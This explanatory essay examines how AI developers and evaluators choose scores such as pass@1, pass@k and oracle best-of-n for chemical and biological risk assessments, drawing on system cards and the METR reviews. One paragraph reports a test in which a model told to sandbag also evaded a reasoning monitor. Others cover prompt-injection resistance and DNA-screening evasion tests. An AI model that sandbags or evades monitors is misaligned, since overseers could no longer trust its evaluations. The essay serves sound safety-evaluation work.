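A trained scientist can reject many bad plans by reading them and learns more than a novice from each failed experiment. A state can add specialised laboratories, staff from several fields and legal cover for buying supplies. For these actors, the oracle best-of-n score may be much closer to what they could achieve, and the trials with novices provide little evidence about them.

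In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 still fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. A model crosses that threshold if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need.

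Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 and the threshold, partly because the model tends to make mistakes that take significant expertise to catch. That reason is strong when the user lacks the expertise, but weaker for a team that has competent scientists and no world-leading specialist, since those scientists may catch many of the mistakes themselves.

The experts who tested Mythos 5.1 disagreed about its value. The biology experts gave its help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means that it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the three chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0. None rated it as equal to a world-leading expert. Experts get more out of a model when they can check its output well, but they also need its help less, so their uplift could be larger or smaller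 than a novice's.

The panel was small. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably falls below the threshold for novel weapons, but notes that the judgement may rest on fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks. With only three chemists, and such wide disagreement among them, one more opinion could change the overall result considerably.

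Another exercise suggests that a model can make up for much of a person's lack of specialist knowledge. Five teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a fictional engineered disease. Each team paired a PhD biologist with someone skilled in using models. The biologist was a plant disease specialist on two teams and a general microbiologist on the other three. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

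The specialists did notice a drawback that the model had not mentioned, so their knowledge still helped. But the exercise weakens the claim that only a specialist can turn a model's suggestions into a good plan. It involved trained biologists, not novices, and they had expert help in using the model. The graders also judged only written plans, which nobody carried out.

Laboratory trials may also underestimate what a novice could do. The METR post points out that such a trial measures the model's ability and the participant's skill in using it together, and many participants are slow to learn. It may also take other people months to build tools that make a new model easier to use. For example, a program that has a second model criticise every plan could do some of the checking that novices don't know how to do. In Zhang and colleagues' study, participants' notes more often described correcting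 a major error when they had models, which suggests that models can already help with checking.

A person who can confirm each stage would also need far fewer attempts than one who can test only the finished product. Models that interpret photographs or measurements more reliably could provide some of that feedback to users who lack the expertise.

The ability to test more plans could narrow the verifier gap even if models got no better at judging them. Suppose 2% of a model's plans would work and each takes two weeks to test reliably. A group that can run one test at a time completes 26 in a year and has a 41% chance of finding a plan that works. If it can run ten tests at once, the chance rises to 99.5%.

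States and large organisations can already run many experiments in parallel. Automated laboratories, where robots run the experiments, might let smaller groups do the same and reduce the handling errors that make a novice's failures hard to interpret. Hong and colleagues mention laboratory automation as one reason not to treat their results as a worst case. Access would still be an obstacle. A company that runs experiments for customers can refuse suspicious orders, and an attacker with a private automated laboratory would need money and people able to run it. An evaluator therefore needs to ask how many physical tests a particular attacker could run and who would interpret the results.

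## Choosing the number to report in a safety assessment

An evaluator who has measured several scores must still choose which should count in a developer's decision about whether to release a model. Official guidance offers little help. In early 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US government's standards institute, NIST, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government testing institutes, does not cover how to interpret results. Developers set their own rules for choosing a score, and often use several in one document.

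### What developers report

Wallace and colleagues scored gpt-oss by pass@1 on biology questions, where they also tried a majority vote (consensus@k), and by pass@12 on hacking challenges. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives both pass@1 and pass@4 on the reverse-engineering test SRE-Bench. It also adds up the tokens from all four attempts, so readers can see how many the higher score required. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein, OpenAI ran both the release model and a version trained not to refuse, and put the better result in its table.

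SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, averages at least ten runs per model on most of its tests. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on its virology troubleshooting test, with a margin of 0.3 points. A margin that small can cover only the variation between runs, because replacing the test's 322 questions with a different 322 could easily move the score by two or three points.

Each number describes a different kind of user:

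| Number | Example | Whose results it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1, or the mean of several runs | Virology questions, GPT-5.5 | Someone who accepts the first answer |
| Consensus@k | Biology questions, gpt-oss | Someone who can ask repeatedly but can't check |
| Pass@k | SRE-Bench, GPT-6 Astra, k = 4 | Someone who always recognises a success |
| Best design | RNA design, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Someone who can measure every design |
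| Median design | RNA design, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Someone who picks a design without measuring any |

*Don't Pass@k* describes another measure, pass^k, the probability that all k attempts are correct. It suits safeguards because they have to hold every time. A safeguard's pass^k is one minus the attacker's pass@k.

An average can make a safeguard look better than it is. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hide instructions in outside content, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has up to a 19% chance of getting through at least once with Astra, and up to a 98% chance with its predecessor.

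### The best design and the median design

In one of Anthropic's biology tests, a model receives measurements of some RNA sequences and must design new ones that score as high as possible. Until June 2026, Anthropic reported only the score of the best design in each run. In its card for Claude Mythos 5, it also reported the median score of all the designs, because the median showed differences between recent models more clearly.

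The two scores also correspond to different users, although Anthropic did not make the change for that reason. Suppose a model proposes five designs that would score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A laboratory that can make and measure all five will find the one that scores 0.9. Someone who can make only one and has to pick it at random will score 0.48 on average, with a 40% chance of beating the median of 0.4.

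A user could also ask the model which of its designs to make. Anthropic now reports how well models rank the top 5% of a separate set of sequences, which gives some idea of how useful that advice would be. The score of the design that the model ranks first would be a more direct measure. If the model ranks its own work well, that score would fall between the scores of the typical design and the best one.

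Anthropic still uses the best design's score for its capability thresholds. It averages that score over eight runs and compares the average with the results of 57 human specialists. A model passes the lower threshold if its average beats the specialists' 75th percentile, and the higher threshold if it beats the best specialist. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 passed the lower threshold.

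One of Mythos 5's eight runs produced a better design than any of the 57 human specialists did, but averaging over runs matters here because the best result in either group depends on luck. If the model's runs were no better than the specialists' results, the model would still get the highest of the 65 scores 12% of the time (8/65).

### Refusals and doubtful passes

Before combining attempts, evaluators have to decide what counts as a success. How they score refusals makes a large difference. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 63.3% with refusals counted as failures and 90.0% with refusals counted as successes. Those figures imply about 16 refusals. SecureBio leaves refused questions out, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86.4%. OpenAI's threshold for this test is 80%, so Astra falls below it only when refusals count as failures.

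Leaving refusals out of the score can mislead when there are many of them. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 on a test about human pathogens, but Opus 4 had refused more than 90% of the questions, and the few it answered may have been easier. GPT-5.5 sometimes refused and then gave part of the correct answer. Testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse avoids most of these problems, if removing the refusals doesn't also change the model's abilities.

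A pass may also not mean that the result works. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to design DNA fragments that would get past the screening used by companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria once, for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic doubts that designs that pass this test would work, and plans to drop it.

A count of pathogens solved at least once is a kind of best-of-n score, so grading errors inflate it, as they do in software tests. The rule for combining results can matter as much as the grader. Anthropic's June definition of "high concern" on this test required a model to evade every screening method for at least one pathogen, while its September definition required success on all ten pathogens.

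OpenAI is retiring a DNA design test for a similar reason. The test used another AI model's predictions as its answer key, so a high score could mean that Astra had learned to copy that model's mistakes. Keeping the best of more attempts would make this worse, because the highest-scoring designs are most likely to benefit from an error in the key.

### The case for the oracle score as a cautious estimate

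The argument for basing a safety decision on the oracle score has four premises:

- An attacker can try many times and needs only one success.
- After the model's release, attackers will get better at finding the successful attempt.
- Evaluators never bring out a model's full ability.
- Underestimating a dangerous model does more harm than overestimating a safe one.

If all four hold, it seems prudent to assume that the attacker can choose perfectly.

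*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) notes that in ordinary use, people typically prompt a model several times and look through the responses for one that works. This fits someone who can recognise a working response, and it also fits an attacker searching source code offline. It fits much less well when each try takes two weeks in a laboratory or risks alerting a defender, so the evaluator has to set k to the number of tries the attacker could make within those limits.

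How much a safety assessment should allow for future improvements in choosing among attempts depends on how the developer releases the model. If anyone can download the weights, the developer can't withdraw them when somebody publishes a better method. A developer that keeps the weights can repeat the test and tighten its safeguards, so it has less need to assume large improvements at the start.

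The evidence for incomplete elicitation is strong. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what a model might do with better prompts, tools or training. Anthropic considers it difficult and error-prone to get the most scientific help out of a model, even for researchers with long experience using one.

Assuming perfect selection does not correct for future improvements in tools. Suppose a model succeeds on 1% of attempts at each of two tasks, so that pass@100 is 63% on both. Better tools might raise the success rate to 30% on one task and leave the other unchanged. The oracle score is the same for both tasks, so it doesn't indicate which one will become easy. It may be too high for one and too low for the other.

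The two mistakes do unequal harm, which is a good reason for caution, but this affects the decision more than the estimate. If releasing a dangerous model without safeguards does 19 times as much harm as restricting a safe one, the developer should add safeguards whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 20. The developer still needs a realistic estimate of that chance. Using the oracle score as the estimate and then applying a strict threshold applies the same caution twice.

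The oracle score is most useful when it is low. If a model rarely succeeds even once in many attempts, despite good tools and a grader that accepts every real success, no method of choosing among those attempts would help. A high score is weaker evidence of what people can achieve in practice, because they may not be able to tell which attempt succeeded.

### Objections and replies

The oracle score may exceed what any real person could achieve. Among 10,000 attempts at a written plan, there may be a sound one that no expert would pick out and no laboratory would have time to find by testing. A better-equipped attacker might find it, but this defense of the score is persuasive only if the evaluator can describe such an attacker and the check they would use.

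Large values of k also reward guessing. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that they give flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer by chance, add noise and make models harder to tell apart. It recommends values of k between 2 and 32. The remedies described earlier, such as using tasks with long answers, prevent much of this guessing. But the recommended range is for comparing training methods, and a safety evaluator who stopped at 32 could miss what an attacker achieves with several hundred offline attempts.

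Models are hard to tell apart by their scores at a large k, because these scores can barely change even when the success rate per attempt rises a lot. The same is true of attacks on live systems, and Anthropic had this problem with its best-design score.

Reporting the number of attempts needed for a 50% chance of success keeps the difference between models visible. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts needs 14, while one that succeeds on 20% needs 4. This number is also more useful to someone planning a defence, who may know roughly how many attempts an attacker could make before being noticed.

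Models can also be compared by the problems they leave unsolved at large k. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) found that after enough attempts, further sampling rarely solves new problems, and it compares models this way. These failures are worth listing by task in a safety assessment, because two models that each solve 90% of the steps in an attack may fail on different steps. An attacker with access to both could use each where it succeeds.

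### When pass@k is not an upper bound

An evaluator often makes fewer attempts than an attacker could. If a model fails all eight attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. At that success rate, an attacker who makes 50 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

The evaluator's set-up can also limit the model's performance. In one version of the RNA test, Anthropic gave each model eight earlier attempts with their scores and asked it to improve on them. It also allowed the models 24 hours of tool use instead of two, and two million tokens instead of one million. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure under these conditions. Eight independent attempts would not have shown this gain. However, an attacker would need real measurements to give the model the same feedback.

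A model might also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. These results don't show that Astra underperforms without being told to. But if a model did so on every attempt, a larger k would not reveal it.

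Assessments may most underestimate what people can do with a model when they ignore the person's own skills. Suppose a task has three stages, and the model succeeds at two of them 90% of the time and at the third 1% of the time. It completes the whole task on 0.8% of attempts, and its pass@10 is 7.8%. Someone who can do the third stage without help would succeed 81% of the time with a single attempt from the model.

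Anthropic's chemistry tests of Mythos 5 fit this pattern. Anthropic reports that the model was more helpful to people with more scientific expertise and more skill in using it, and that its abilities quickly diminished when users steered it poorly. A test of the model alone can therefore understate what an expert would achieve with it and overstate what a novice would. Human trials directly measure what people achieve with the model, but they are slow and expensive.

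### What outside reviewers asked for

METR reviewed OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss before the model's release. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR's count by category adds up to eight, perhaps because it considered one urgent recommendation only partly addressed.

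Two of the urgent recommendations are directly relevant to best-of-n scores. METR asked for plots of how scores in biology and hacking rise as the model uses more computing power. It accepted OpenAI's response, although OpenAI had published such plots for only one evaluation. METR also asked OpenAI to clarify what computing power, expertise and data it assumed a poorly resourced attacker would have, and OpenAI added a description to its paper.

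The unresolved recommendation was to publish clear criteria for rating a model "High". OpenAI replied that it considers test results together with threat models and safeguards. It later said it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. OpenAI's o3 had already scored above the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so the rating might have depended on the fourth, and an early version of that test had overestimated performance. Without the thresholds, an outsider can't tell whether a different score, or a different rule for counting attempts, would have changed the decision.

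In September 2026, the outside reviewers of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 assessment also suspected that the RNA test gave the model too little computing power. They estimated that the human specialists had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. By their figures, a million tokens cost $50, while two to three hours of a specialist's time would cost $300 to $750. They asked Anthropic to raise the limit, show how the score changes with more computing power, or justify the limit.

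The better results in the version with more time and tokens are consistent with this suspicion but don't confirm it, because the models in that version also had earlier attempts to learn from. Rerunning the original test with two million tokens and reporting how many runs reached the limit would settle the question cheaply.

### A reporting template

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) offers a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied it to three developers' reports from spring 2025. An evaluator could add to such a checklist a short table with a row for each type of actor.

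In the invented example below, a model writes plans for a set of laboratory tasks. For simplicity, 4% of its plans for each task are sound, and each actor can draw up to 100 plans. The third column gives the share of sound plans and the share of faulty plans that the actor's check accepts, followed by the cost of the check.

| Number | Result | Check | Conclusion it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
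| Pass@1 | 4% | None | What someone gets by using the first plan |
| Oracle, k = 10 | 34% | Perfect | How often ten plans include a sound one |
| Oracle, k = 100 | 98% | Perfect | A sound plan nearly always exists, but someone has to find it |
| Novice, model as judge | 11% | 60% and 20%, $1 per plan | What a novice could reach without outside help |
| Scientist, by reading | 40% | 80% and 5%, $50 per plan | What one trained person could reach without experiments |
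| Team, up to five experiments | 91% | Scientist's reading, then a reliable test at $10,000 | What a funded group could reach |

The novice and the scientist each take the first plan that passes their check, so their scores follow from the precision formula given earlier. Each plan that the scientist accepts has a 40% chance of being sound, and testing five of them would find a sound one 92% of the time. The team's score is slightly lower because some pools contain fewer than five plans that the scientist accepts.

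Reporting only pass@1 would hide the danger posed by a funded team, while the oracle score alone would suggest that a novice was almost as dangerous as the team. The table supports strong safeguards against the kind of access the team has, such as securing the weights and vetting organisations that get an unrestricted version.

The report should also give the uncertainty in each check. If the evaluator estimated the scientist's 5% error rate from 100 faulty plans, the true rate could be from about 1.6% to 11.3%. The scientist's score could then be as high as 67% or as low as 23%. The evaluator could narrow that range by asking the scientist to judge more faulty plans, but not by running more attempts with the model.

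Beside the table, the evaluator should list the model version, its tools and token limit, how refusals were treated, and the largest k measured directly, because changing any of these could change every row. Since success rates vary across real tasks, the evaluator should calculate each row separately for each task and then average the results.

The developer should set the threshold before seeing the results, and state it in the same terms as the score. For example, a threshold taken from experts who answered each question once is comparable with pass@1 but not with pass@100. The definition of success has to match too. Suppose the developer has promised extra safeguards if novices succeed more than 10% of the time. The novice's 11% would trigger them if success means choosing a sound plan. If it means finishing the laboratory work, and novices carry out a sound plan correctly one time in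 five, the figure is about 2% and the developer doesn't have to add the safeguards. As a compromise, METR suggests that developers whose tests keep changing update their thresholds regularly and share them with the public or outside reviewers before each evaluation begins.
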